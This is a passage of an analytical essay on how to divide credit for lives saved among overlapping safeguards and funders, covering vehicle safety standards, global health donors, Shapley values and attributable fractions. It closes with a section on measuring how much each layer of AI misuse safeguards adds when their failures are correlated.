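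The most recent total comes from an NHTSA press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which reports that the agency's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. Kahane's estimates start in 1960, but the difference is small because those for 1960 to 1967 add up to only 1,829 lives. Subtracting his figures for 1968 to 2012 from the new total leaves about 248,000 lives for the next seven years, or about 35,000 a year. That rate falls between his estimate of 27,621 for 2012 and the press release's figure of about 40,000 for 2019.

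The scope is similar too. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), one of the studies behind the press release, also covers cars and light trucks and uses benefit estimates based on NHTSA's evaluations of individual technologies. The new total therefore looks like a continuation of the old one. Even if NHTSA has changed the order in which it removes technologies, that would affect only how it divides the total.

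The press release does change who gets the credit, because it says the standards prevented these deaths. Manufacturers installed some of the technologies voluntarily, and Simons and colleagues attribute only 63% of the $17.3 trillion in benefits to NHTSA's requirements. The press release gives the full $17.3 trillion, so its count of prevented deaths presumably also includes those prevented by voluntary installations. Kahane's report separates the two for deaths and attributes 65,563 of the 613,501 lives saved, or 11%, to voluntary improvements. However, he credits a standard in force with all the lives saved by technology that complied with it, even if manufacturers would have installed that technology anyway.

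All these totals compare the actual world with one in which cars kept their 1950s technology and nothing else changed. Kahane points out that if cars had stayed that dangerous, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have driven less at the riskiest times. The totals do not estimate how many people would have died if the government had never regulated car safety.

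### Reversing the order

Suppose the technologies had arrived in the opposite order and each still averted the same percentage of the remaining deaths. Air bags would avert 253 of the 1,000 deaths and leave 747. Belts would avert 42% of those, or about 314, and leave 433. Columns would avert 12.1% of the 433, or about 52. The total is still 619, but air bags now get almost twice as much credit, and columns get less than half as much.

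The assumption of constant percentages is necessary because no car ever had both air bags and a rigid steering column, so nobody can measure how well air bags would have worked in such a car. Air bags and energy-absorbing columns both cushion a driver in a frontal crash, so air bags might well have averted more than 25.3% of deaths in cars with rigid columns.

When safeguards overlap, as these do, the chronological rule favours the older ones. If 1,000 people would die without either of two technologies, and each technology halves the number of deaths, the older gets credit for 500 lives and the newer for 250. If either safeguard alone would be enough, as with the child protected from malaria by a bed net and a medicine, the older gets all the credit. But if both are necessary, as with the child who needed both the Hib and the measles vaccines, the newer gets all the credit, because the child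 would have died without it.

The chronological rule suits an agency that wants to judge its past decisions. When NHTSA decided whether to require air bags, cars already had belts and energy-absorbing columns, so 129 is the right number for that decision. But the rule is a poor way to compare the technologies, because older ones get more credit partly for having come first.

### Preventive before curative

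The Lives Saved Tool, software for planning maternal and child health programmes, credits interventions in the order they act. Walker and colleagues explain that it starts with preventive interventions, from those around conception through pregnancy, birth and childhood. It then credits curative interventions only with the deaths they avert among those that prevention did not.

When two preventive interventions act on the same cause of death, the tool divides their joint effect in proportion to each one's increase in coverage multiplied by its effectiveness. It does the same for curative interventions. Walker and colleagues give an example of two interventions against pneumonia. Coverage of A, which is 40% effective, rises from 30% to 50%, and coverage of B, which is 50% effective, rises from 40% to 50%.

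- A's weight is (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.08.
- B's weight is (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.05.
- A therefore gets 0.08 / 0.13 = 61.5% of the lives saved, and B gets 38.5%.

If there were 1,000 pneumonia deaths at the old coverage, the two increases together would avert about 148. The tool would credit A with 91 and B with 57, while averaging over both possible orders would give 88 and 60. The choice of rule makes little difference here because the effects are small and hardly overlap.

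Putting prevention first can matter much more. Suppose that 1,000 children would die of pneumonia, a vaccine would prevent half of the deaths, and antibiotics would cure 80% of the children who would otherwise die. Together they would save 900. The tool's rule credits the vaccine with 500 and the antibiotics with 400, although antibiotics alone would save 800. The rule makes sense as a description of what happened to each child, because a child who never catches pneumonia doesn't need antibiotics. But it would mislead a health ministry that already provides antibiotics and is considering the vaccine, which would save only another 100 children.

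The same rule would give stability control much more credit, because it prevents crashes, whereas belts and air bags protect people during them. In the example with 100 recorded deaths, the chronological rule credits stability control with 19 of the 213 lives saved because it is the newest safeguard. If it were counted first, it would get 16% of the 313 potential deaths, or 50 lives.

The other three car technologies all act during a crash, so the preventive and curative categories don't separate them. Dividing their 619 lives in proportion to effectiveness assigns 94 to columns, 328 to belts and 197 to air bags. Kahane considered a proportional rule, under which a technology's credit wouldn't depend on when it was introduced. He rejected it partly because it requires knowing each technology's effect on its own, which NHTSA can't measure for most of them.

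The Lives Saved Tool's rule uses only data the tool already needs to calculate the total, so it is practical for routine reports in countries with limited data. But its percentages don't show how much the interventions overlap, and they reflect each intervention's starting coverage only through the increase in coverage.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. Let *v*(*S*) be the number of deaths averted by a set of safeguards *S*, which is D(none) − D(*S*). If there are *n* safeguards, the share of safeguard *i* is

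φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* that does not include *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of safeguards in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the safeguards in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. With three safeguards, this fraction is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one other safeguard, and 1/3 when *i* comes last. The second bracket is the number of additional deaths that *i* averts when added to *S*.

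For the steering columns, the calculation is

121 × 1/3 + 70.2 × 1/6 + 90.4 × 1/6 + 52.4 × 1/3 = 84.6.

Columns add 70.2 to belts alone and 90.4 to air bags alone. Listing all six orders gives the same result.

| Order in which the technologies arrive | Columns | Belts | Air bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns, belts, air bags | 121 | 369 | 129 |
| Columns, air bags, belts | 121 | 276 | 222 |
| Belts, columns, air bags | 70 | 420 | 129 |
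| Belts, air bags, columns | 52 | 420 | 147 |
| Air bags, columns, belts | 90 | 276 | 253 |
| Air bags, belts, columns | 52 | 314 | 253 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 85 | 346 | 189 |

The shares sum to 619 before rounding. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the combined effect.
- Symmetry: two safeguards that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal shares.
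- Null player: a safeguard that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an evaluator splits the deaths into groups, such as men and women, and calculates the shares for each group, they add up to the shares for everyone.

The chronological rule violates symmetry, since it gives 500 lives to one of two equally effective technologies and 250 to the other. The Shapley value gives each 375.

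Proportional rules can divide credit badly because they lack additivity. Suppose that 70 people are in danger. Either A or C alone would save the same 40, and only B would save the other 30. Dividing the 70 lives in proportion to what each safeguard would save alone gives A and C about 25 each and B only about 19. B ranks last and loses credit for 11 people whom nothing else could have saved. The Shapley value is additive, so it divides the credit for each group separately, giving A and C 20 each and B 30.

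The Shapley value's main disadvantage is that it requires the number of deaths under every combination of safeguards. For the three car technologies, at least two of the eight death counts can't come from crash data, because they combine air bags with rigid columns.

Gaps in the data can be filled by assuming that a safeguard reduces harm by the same percentage with or without the others, but that assumption is doubtful even where data exist. Kahane reports that air bags reduce serious injuries by 21% among people without seat belts and by 12% among people with them. If air bags averted 35% of deaths among unbelted drivers instead of 25.3%, the share for belts would fall from 346 to 301, and the share for air bags would rise from 189 to 235. The combined effect and the chronological credits would not change, because neither depends on what air bags do for unbelted drivers.

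The shares also depend on what counts as one safeguard. Lives saved by all the technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, and Kahane attributes much of that increase to state laws that required people to wear the belts already in their cars. He credits the effect of these laws to belts. If we assume, for simplicity, that nobody would wear a belt without a law, we could instead treat belts and laws as two safeguards that save lives only in combination. The Shapley value would then give them 161 lives each, or 322 together, instead of 346. The share for columns would rise to 92 and the share for air bags to 205, although neither device had changed.

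The Shapley value is the best way to divide credit when the order in which safeguards were introduced is irrelevant and there is good evidence about how many lives each combination of them would save. It also shares credit sensibly when safeguards are jointly necessary, whereas a rule that divides credit in proportion to what each would do alone fails. If a child needs both the Hib and measles vaccines to survive, neither would save the child alone, so the proportional rule would have to divide zero by zero. The Shapley value gives each vaccine half the credit for saving the child.

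### Average attributable fractions

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to divide disease among its causes. Eide and Gefeller introduced it in 1995 as the average attributable fraction. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) uses chronic cough as an example. Smoking has an attributable fraction of 41.2%, and smoking and dust at work have a joint fraction of 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, the sequential attributable fraction of dust is the difference between the two, 10.0%.

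A risk factor's average attributable fraction is the mean of its sequential fractions over every order of removal, so it is the factor's Shapley value as a share of all cases. Suppose dust alone had a fraction of 16% (an invented figure). Removing dust first would leave 35.2% for smoking. The averages would be 38.2% for smoking and 13.0% for dust, which sum to 51.2%.

Mason and Tu prefer to put risk factors in the order in which they cause one another. A mother's smoking can lead to low birthweight, which can affect a child's intellectual development. If smoking comes first, it is counted as causing the harm it does through low birthweight, and low birthweight is counted as causing only the harm that remains. This method suits researchers who want to know how a harm develops, but they must know the causal order, and some risk factors have no causal order.

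They also object that averaging does not allow for interactions between risk factors. The method gives no separate figure for an interaction, but the joint fraction includes it, and averaging divides it among the factors involved. They quote a stronger objection from Rowe and colleagues, that completely eliminating one risk factor while the others stay the same is unrealistic. Averaging gives weight to many such scenarios, just as the Shapley value for cars gives weight to a world with air bags and rigid columns.

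The causal definitions in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* deal with part of that objection. They define the sequential fraction of factor *j*, after the removal of a set of factors *S*, as

(cases without *S* − cases without *S* and *j*) / actual cases.

Each step starts from the number of cases remaining after the previous one, so the fractions sum to the joint fraction in any order. The definition still applies when removing one factor changes the others. For example, a better diet prevents some strokes directly, but it also lowers blood pressure, which leaves fewer strokes for blood pressure treatment to prevent. The usual calculations account for the strokes already prevented but not for the change in blood pressure. A similar error would arise on the roads if air bags made drivers less likely to wear seat belts.

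To estimate these fractions, Ferguson and his co-authors fitted a causal model to data on stroke patients and comparable people without stroke in 32 countries. They then simulated how removing each risk factor would change the other factors and the number of strokes. The ten risk factors can be removed in about 3.6 million orders, so they sampled orders at random, and they recommend sampling at least 1,000. They found that ignoring the causal links can badly distort individual sequential fractions, though it may distort the averages less because errors in different directions partly cancel.

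### What removing a safeguard would cost now

A safeguard's last-in effect is how many more people would die if it disappeared today, and its past credit can't measure that. In the car example, we calculate the effect by dividing the 381 current deaths by the fraction of deaths that remain with the safeguard in place, then subtracting 381. For belts, this gives 381 / 0.58 − 381, or 276 additional deaths.

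| | Columns | Belts | Air bags | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, newest removed first | 121 | 369 | 129 | 619 |
| Credit, order reversed | 52 | 314 | 253 | 619 |
| Credit in proportion to effectiveness | 94 | 328 | 197 | 619 |
| Shapley value | 85 | 346 | 189 | 619 |
| Additional deaths if only this one were removed | 52 | 276 | 129 | 457 |

No rule that divides the full 619 lives can match the last row, because the last-in effects sum to only 457. Because the technologies overlap, the other 162 lives would still be saved if any one technology were removed, but not if several were. For example, removing both belts and air bags would lead to 498 additional deaths, more than the 405 obtained by adding their last-in effects (276 + 129).

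The chronological credit for air bags equals their last-in effect only while they are the newest technology. In the example with stability control, credit for air bags rises from 34 to 40 lives, although removing them would still result in 34 more deaths.

NHTSA publishes both the number of lives credited to each safeguard and the number of additional deaths expected without it. For 2012, Kahane credits belts with 15,485 lives, but the agency officially estimates that 12,174 more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt and cars had otherwise stayed the same. Kahane credits air bags with 2,930 lives, compared with an official estimate of 2,213. Using the credits to predict the effect of removing either safeguard would overestimate the additional deaths by about 27% for belts and 32% for air bags.

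Totals over long periods are even less useful for this purpose. Energy-absorbing columns are credited with saving 79,989 lives since 1960, and air bags with 42,856. Columns have the larger total because most of the lives credited to them date from before air bags were common. In 2012 alone, air bags were credited with 2,930 lives and columns with 2,407.

Repealing a legal requirement also would not necessarily remove the technology. Manufacturers might keep installing air bags without a law because buyers want them. A government considering repeal would have to estimate how many new cars would be built without air bags, then apply the last-in effect to those cars alone.

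## When several organisations claim the same lives

A bed net saves a child only if someone pays for it and someone delivers it, and each organisation involved can report the child's survival as its own result. This overlap depends on what each organisation would have done without the others, whereas the overlap between safeguards, such as a net and a malaria medicine, depends on how they work and who receives them.

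Both kinds appear in the figures of the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis (TB) and malaria in low- and middle-income countries.

### What "supported programmes" meant

In 2012, the Fund reported that programmes it supported had saved 8.7 million lives since 2002. *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* (McCoy, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) examined how the Fund calculated this number. The Fund estimated the lives saved by each of three interventions separately, comparing the actual world with one that lacked that intervention, and then added the results.

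- For HIV drugs, it used a model in which half of untreated patients die within a year and the rest within two, with some regional adjustments.
- For TB, it counted 0.33 lives saved for every course of treatment.
- For bed nets, it assumed that each net protects an average of 0.73 children under five, and that nets reduce these children's deaths from all causes by 17%.

The 17.8 million TB treatments in the report would account for about 5.9 million of the 8.7 million lives saved. But countries were treating TB long before the Fund began work in 2002. McCoy and colleagues calculate that using TB death rates from 1995 as the counterfactual would reduce the 5.9 million to between a quarter and a third of that number. That would lower the total by about four million.

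Adding the three results also counts a patient with both HIV and TB twice. McCoy and colleagues think this was rare, because the Fund mainly supported HIV treatment in southern and East Africa and TB treatment in Asia.

The overlap between organisations was much larger. The Fund counted everyone on HIV drugs in a national programme, whoever paid for the rest of their care, if its support met three conditions. It had to finance an essential part of the programme, such as drugs or laboratory tests. Its grants had to be performing adequately. And it had to have spent at least $50 million on HIV in the country over three years, or at least a third as much as the government spent. The Fund therefore claimed a much larger share of the results than it had funded.

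| In low- and middle-income countries, 2010 | Share of results counted by the Fund | Share of programme funding from the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 10% |
| TB treatment | 67% | 11% |
| Bed nets | 62% | 45% |

Other agencies counted the same patients. At the end of 2010, the Fund reported supporting 3.0 million people on HIV drugs, and PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme, reported 3.2 million. Together they supported 4.7 million people, so 1.5 million were in both counts. Adding the two figures would overstate the number of patients by about a third, even before including any claims the patients' own governments could make.

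McCoy and colleagues recommend estimating the lives saved in each country once, for all contributors together. An agency that needs its own figure can multiply that total by its share of the funding.

### Why the Fund counts national totals

The Global Fund has moved further from dividing the credit. According to its *Results Methodology*, since 2017 it has counted the full national results of every country where it invests, however small its contribution. It counts people who have both HIV and TB only under HIV, which removes the overlap between the two. Its *2026 Results Report* (2026) gives a total of 72 million lives saved since 2002.

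The Fund defends this approach with the example of a national HIV programme. The Fund buys the medicines, PEPFAR pays for clinics and laboratory tests, and the government runs the supply chain. The programme needs all three, so the Fund argues that dividing the patients among them would be arbitrary, and that the partners "ought to cite the same results". It adds that national totals prevent it from celebrating its own grants while a country falls behind.

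If all three partners are essential, each has a last-in effect equal to that of the whole programme, which is a good reason to publish the national total. But the total does not measure what the Fund contributed, and many contributions are easier to separate than those in the example. If a donor pays for a tenth of a country's nets and nobody else would replace them, its withdrawal would leave the country with a tenth fewer nets. Under the Fund's current rule, a small grant can add as many lives to the Fund's total as a large one.

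Readers can also miss the distinction between the Fund and the programmes it supports. The Jamaica Observer headline *Global Fund reports 70m lives saved* (2025) leaves out the programmes. The Fund recalculates the whole series each year with new data and models, and warns that its totals are not comparable from one year to the next. The rise from 70 to 72 million therefore does not mean that two million lives were saved in a year.

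The 72 million also combines three different counterfactuals. For HIV, the Fund assumes no drugs and, from 2017, no prevention programmes either. For TB, it assumes no treatment but the same number of cases. For malaria, it keeps each person's risk of death at its 2000 level. The total therefore includes the benefit of TB treatment that existed before the Fund, but excludes the benefit of malaria control already in place in 2000.

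### The estimate for USAID

The best-known recent claim of this kind is about the US Agency for International Development (USAID). *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the agency's funding prevented 91.8 million deaths from 2001 to 2021 (95% confidence interval 85.7 to 98.3 million).

The researchers used data from 133 countries and divided USAID's annual spending per person into four levels, from less than $2 to more than $7. Their model estimated how death rates within a country changed with the level of funding, after adjusting for national income, health spending, sanitation and other conditions. At the highest level, the age-adjusted death rate was 15% lower than at the lowest (95% confidence interval 7% to 22%). They then simulated zero USAID funding with everything else unchanged. As a check, they ran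 the model on deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, and found no significant association.

The simulation is meant to estimate USAID's last-in effect. But the main model does not adjust for aid from other donors. If those donors increased their spending in the same countries at the same time, the model would attribute some of their effect to USAID. "Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?", an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes this objection.

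A later estimate makes the objection more persuasive. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* cites both the 15% reduction for USAID and a 23% reduction, estimated across 93 countries, associated with high levels of official aid from all donors. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) argues that these figures cannot both be right, since USAID provided only about a sixth of official aid at its peak. They could both be right if other donors depended on USAID, because its last-in effect could then be most of the combined effect. It seems more likely that the USAID figure includes part of what other donors achieved.

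Reason also compares the 92 million with the worldwide fall in mortality. If the death rate of 2001 had continued, 79 million more people would have died by 2021, or 160 million after adjusting for an ageing population. USAID could have saved more lives than either figure, because it was already working in 2001 and death rates could have risen without it. Still, 92 million is 58% of the 160 million, which is a lot to attribute to one agency.

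The estimate also has internal problems. Cavalcanti and colleagues give the 91.8 million as 7.0% of all deaths in the period, which implies about 62 million deaths a year in the 133 countries. Reason quotes a United Nations figure of 52 million for the whole world in 2001. The confidence interval is also suspiciously narrow, extending only about 7% either side of the total, although the 15% reduction at the highest funding level could be as small as 7% or as large as 22%. *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the suspicion that careful selection of control variables produced such strong results, but does not establish it. The total is probably too high, and it is much less certain than its interval suggests.

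Cavalcanti and colleagues forecast 1.8 million additional deaths in 2025 from the cuts to USAID. Estimates built up from individual programmes are lower. Reason reports that the Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates 500,000 to one million by combining the actual cuts with the number of lives each programme saves per dollar. Cavalcanti and colleagues say their estimates are higher than others partly because they include the effects of education, clean water and poverty relief. A count based on health programmes would miss some of those effects, so part of the gap between the two forecasts comes from what each one counts rather than from error.

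### Whether the totals can be added

Cavalcanti and colleagues cite an estimate that PEPFAR had saved more than 25 million lives by 2024. The corresponding figures are 92 million for USAID and 72 million for the Global Fund, and Gavi says its vaccines have prevented 18.8 million future deaths. These four figures add up to about 208 million, but the sum is meaningless because the programmes overlap. USAID carried out 60% of PEPFAR's HIV assistance to individual countries in 2023, and it pledged $1.16 billion to Gavi for 2020 to 2023. If USAID paid for a patient's care through PEPFAR in a country where the Global Fund invests, all three totals can include that patient.

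PEPFAR and the Fund could compare their patient numbers to find the 1.5 million people they had both counted. An evaluator using a statistical model of national death rates can't subtract the overlap this way, because the model has no list of patients. To find the donors' combined effect, the evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without any of their aid.

Smaller organisations face the same problem. Last Mile Health, a charity that supports community health workers in Ethiopia, Liberia, Malawi and Sierra Leone, says its estimate of lives saved may count the same child several times across years or illnesses. The charity also assumes that nobody else would have acted if it had not. So a child its health workers treat for malaria one year and pneumonia the next could count as two lives, and if the Global Fund paid for the malaria medicine, the Fund could count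 the child too.

This openness is useful because it lets readers know that the estimate can count the same child more than once. But they cannot correct the estimate without knowing the size of the overlap. If the charity's records identify individual children, it could publish how many were treated more than once.

### When one donor changes what another does

An organisation's marginal effect is its last-in effect, meaning the extra lives saved by adding its work to that of the other organisations, adjusted for how the others would have reacted if it had not taken part. Those reactions can make its marginal effect larger or smaller than its own contribution.

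Leverage means that one donor brings in another's money. In Sempere's example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on nets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. Gates would otherwise have spent its money on something half as valuable. Without AMF, the world would lose $1.4 million worth of nets but gain $200,000 worth of value from Gates's other spending, so AMF's marginal effect is $1.2 million. Without Gates, the world would lose only the $400,000 worth of nets that Gates funded.

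Funging means that one donor displaces another. For example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on nets. If it had not, the British government's Department for International Development (DFID) would have spent $500,000 on nets. DFID instead spends that money on something half as valuable. AMF's marginal effect is then its $1 million, minus the $500,000 DFID would have spent on nets, plus the $250,000 worth of good DFID does elsewhere, or $750,000.

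| Value in dollars' worth of nets | AMF | Other donor | Sum | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage: marginal effects | 1,200,000 | 400,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Leverage: Shapley values | 1,100,000 | 300,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Funging: marginal effects | 750,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Funging: Shapley values | 875,000 | 375,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 |

The marginal effects add up to more than the actual total under leverage, as they do for jointly necessary safeguards, and to less under funging, as they do for redundant ones. The Shapley values add up to the actual total in both cases.

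Shapley values can also credit an organisation for something it did not do. If DFID could use its $500,000 only for nets, and AMF funded them first, DFID would spend nothing. Its marginal effect would be zero, but its Shapley value would be $250,000, because it would have funded the nets if AMF had not.

### The case for Shapley values

Sempere prefers Shapley values partly because they add up to the total and do not depend on who acts first. Suppose a government builds vaccination clinics, and a charity then sends reminders that bring more people in. The charity could claim all the additional vaccinations because the clinics already existed. If the charity had been ready first and the clinics had come later, the government could have claimed them, but each organisation's Shapley value would be the same in either order.

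His stronger argument is about coordination. Suppose twenty people can either each do a solo project worth 10 units, for a total of 200, or all join one project that is worth 100 and needs every one of them. Each person's marginal effect in the joint project is 100, so people who compare marginal effects will choose it over working alone. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so comparing Shapley values would lead them to work alone and produce twice as much.

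But suppose the other 19 have already committed to the joint project. The 20th person would get 5 units of credit for joining and 10 for working alone. Someone who followed these shares would leave, and the group would lose 100 units to gain 10. Sempere gives an informal proof that donors who each maximise Shapley value per dollar will also maximise the total. The proof treats each dollar as a separate participant and funds the most valuable dollars first. But a dollar's value depends on which other dollars people spend, just as the 20th person's value depends on the other 19. The group can avoid both mistakes by comparing the totals of whole plans, 200 and 100, before anyone commits.

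### How the list of participants changes the shares

Shapley values also depend on whether the evaluator counts a group as one participant or several. In Sempere's example, an Indian state with ten million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35%. The reminders add 500,000 vaccinations, but only because the government's clinics exist, so the charity gets half the credit for them. If the evaluator instead counts the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity is one of 11 participants and gets one eleventh of the credit.

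| Government counted as | Vaccinations credited to the charity | Charity's cost per vaccination | Government's cost per vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 organisation | 250,000 | $0.40 | $18.46 |
| 10 agencies | 45,455 | $2.20 | $17.37 |
| 100 agencies | 4,950 | $20.20 | $17.17 |

Sempere observes that the charity is more cost-effective in the first two cases. Extending his example to 100 agencies reverses the ranking, although the number of vaccinations and the money spent stay the same. One solution is to divide the credit between blocs first and then within each bloc, as the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. The charity would then keep its 250,000 no matter how many agencies the government had, but someone would still have to decide which organisations form a bloc.

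The full list of participants is rarely known. Sempere imagines that saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator that recommends it, a philosopher who popularises it and a donor who gives $5,000. If all four are necessary, the donor's share is a quarter of a life. With 100 necessary participants, the share would be a hundredth, and credit for one whole life would seem to cost the donor $500,000 instead of $5,000. An evaluator can publish its list of participants along with the shares. If everyone on the list is necessary, leaving out another necessary participant inflates all the shares by the same proportion, so they can still be compared within the programme. They can be compared with another programme's shares only if both lists are equally complete.

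McCoy and colleagues' rule, which divides credit in proportion to funding, avoids some of these difficulties. It needs only the accounts, and splitting an organisation does not change anyone else's share. But it can greatly undervalue cheap contributions. The charity that sent reminders provided 0.17% of the money, so it would be credited with about 5,800 vaccinations, although half a million would not have happened without the charity.

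### Choosing the next grant

A funder deciding where to give next needs to know what its own money would change. In the case where DFID can spend its money only on nets, AMF's Shapley value is $750,000 but its marginal effect is $500,000. Suppose AMF could instead spend its $1 million on another project worth $600,000. Switching would raise the total value from $1 million to $1.1 million, because DFID would still provide $500,000 worth of nets. Judged by its Shapley value, however, AMF should stay with the nets, since $750,000 is more than $600,000.

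Parfit rejected using shares to guide action in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called the idea that the good a person does is an equal share of what the group achieves the share-of-the-total view. On this view, one of the four rescuers in his second rescue mission, described earlier, should abandon 100 miners to save 50 people elsewhere.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that an equal share leaves out what the person could do alone. Sempere includes such alternatives when he calculates the Gates Foundation's share. If we do the same here, the person adds 50 lives when first, second or third to join the group, and 100 when last. The average is 62.5, which is more than the 50 lives the person would save by leaving, so the person stays. This reply works, but anyone with enough information to calculate the 62.5 already knows that staying saves 100 people and leaving saves 50.

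Parfit instead asks what difference an act makes and, when several people act together, what difference their acts make as a set. The second question matters when either of two donors would fully fund a programme if the other withdrew. As with the net and the medicine, each donor's marginal effect is zero, but the programme would close if both withdrew.

### A ledger for one bednet programme

Organisations can keep these numbers separate by publishing a shared ledger. In a hypothetical programme, 200,000 nets avert 200 deaths, one for every 1,000 nets. An international fund buys 120,000 of the nets, a charity buys the other 80,000, and the health ministry distributes them all, which nobody else could do. If the charity had not taken part, the fund would have spent $160,000 to replace half of the charity's nets. The fund now spends that money on another programme, where it averts 20 deaths.

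| Organisation | Spending | Deaths averted by the programme | Marginal effect | Reported share, by funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International fund | $480,000 | 200 | 120 | 96 |
| Charity | $320,000 | 200 | 60 | 64 |
| Health ministry | $200,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| All three together | $1,000,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The charity's marginal effect is 60 because, without it, 40 more people would die in this programme and 20 more in the other. The ministry's is 200 because nobody would receive nets without it. These individual effects sum to 380, so the last row must come from a separate comparison in which all three organisations withdraw.

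All three organisations can cite the programme total, as the Global Fund wants, provided they say it belongs to all of them. An organisation adding up its results across many programmes should use its reported shares. Only the marginal effects are useful for deciding whether to continue. Dividing credit in proportion to funding gives every organisation the same cost per death averted, here $5,000, so it cannot show where money does more good. Using marginal effects, the cost per death averted is $1,000 for the ministry, $4,000 for the fund and about $5,300 for the charity.

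The ledger should also include the rule used to calculate the shares. If we ignore the fund's offer to replace some of the nets, the Shapley value gives the ministry 100 deaths averted, the fund 60 and the charity 40. The ministry then gets the most credit instead of the least.

Before dividing the total, the organisations must account for any overlap between safeguards. Suppose the same children also receive malaria medicine, and the nets avert 200 deaths without the medicine but only 120 when it is already in place. If the medicine's funders report all the deaths it would avert on its own, the nets' total has to be 120, and the shares by funding fall to 58 for the fund, 38 for the charity and 24 for the ministry.

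## Measuring what each layer of AI safeguards adds

AI developers can measure overlap more easily than health ministries or road agencies can, because they can switch off one safeguard in a test and see what gets through without putting anyone at risk. But these tests count blocked requests, and estimating how many deaths the safeguards avert takes several more steps.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a set that a developer might use for an AI assistant:

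- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests.
- An input classifier checks each request and blocks it if it looks harmful. An output classifier then checks the answer.
- Account monitoring suspends and eventually bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and identity checks make it harder for them to open new accounts.
- Response after detection closes gaps. The developer pays people to report ways around the safeguards and updates the model and classifiers every day.

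The first two kinds of safeguard act on single requests, and any one of them can stop a request on its own. Account monitoring acts on people, and response after detection changes how well the other layers work in future.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

Suppose people send 100,000 harmful requests, and each of two classifiers, A and B, misses 10% of them when tested alone. If the classifiers fail independently, B misses 10% of the 10,000 requests that A misses, so 1,000 get past both. If they share weaknesses and both miss the same 4% of all requests, 4,000 get through.

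| Requests, out of 100,000 | Independent layers | Layers with shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each layer alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by both layers | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Combined effect | 99,000 | 96,000 |
| First-in effect of each layer | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Last-in effect of each layer | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Shapley share of each layer | 49,500 | 48,000 |
| Conditional failure rate | 10% | 40% |

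The conditional failure rate, which is how often a safeguard fails in the cases that earlier safeguards missed, shows most clearly whether the layers share weaknesses. B misses 10% of the requests that reach it when the layers are independent and 40% when they share weaknesses. The Shapley share, which is the average of the first-in and last-in effects, is a poor warning of shared weaknesses because it falls by only 3% even though four times as many harmful requests get through.

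Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for the share of requests that two layers both miss. If the layers miss *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the requests, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

In the example, this share is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of one-third raises it from 1% to 4%. The second layer is still worth having because it blocks 6,000 requests that the first misses.

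Logs from a running system do not show this overlap. If A checks every request and B checks only the ones A allows, the logs for layers with shared weaknesses will show 90,000 requests blocked by A and 6,000 by B. If the developer swaps their order, the figures swap too. The logs record the first layer's first-in effect and the second layer's last-in effect, so one of two equally good classifiers looks 15 times as useful as the other.

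### Testing with layers switched on and off

A factorial design, which tests every combination of layers, would measure every effect in the table, but five layers would require 32 combinations. If the developer only wants last-in effects, six are enough: the full set and the five sets that each leave out one layer.

The effect of classifiers that only allow or block requests is easy to measure. The developer can run every classifier on every request without blocking anything, record the results, and count how many requests each combination of classifiers would have missed. Refusal training needs a separate test with a version of the model without that training, because the training changes the model's answers and therefore what the output classifier has to check.

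The test must be large enough to find requests that get past both layers. In a test of 1,000 requests, we would expect ten to get through if the layers in the example are independent and 40 if they share weaknesses, a difference that is usually large enough to distinguish the two cases. But if each layer missed only 1% of requests, independent layers would both miss one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 would probably find none, which would be consistent with a joint miss rate as high as 0.3%, thirty times the rate for independent layers. The developer could test more efficiently by collecting requests that A is known to miss and testing B only on those. With 1,000 of them, the developer could estimate a conditional failure rate of 40% to within about three percentage points.

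This method stops working when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on software almost never failing, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

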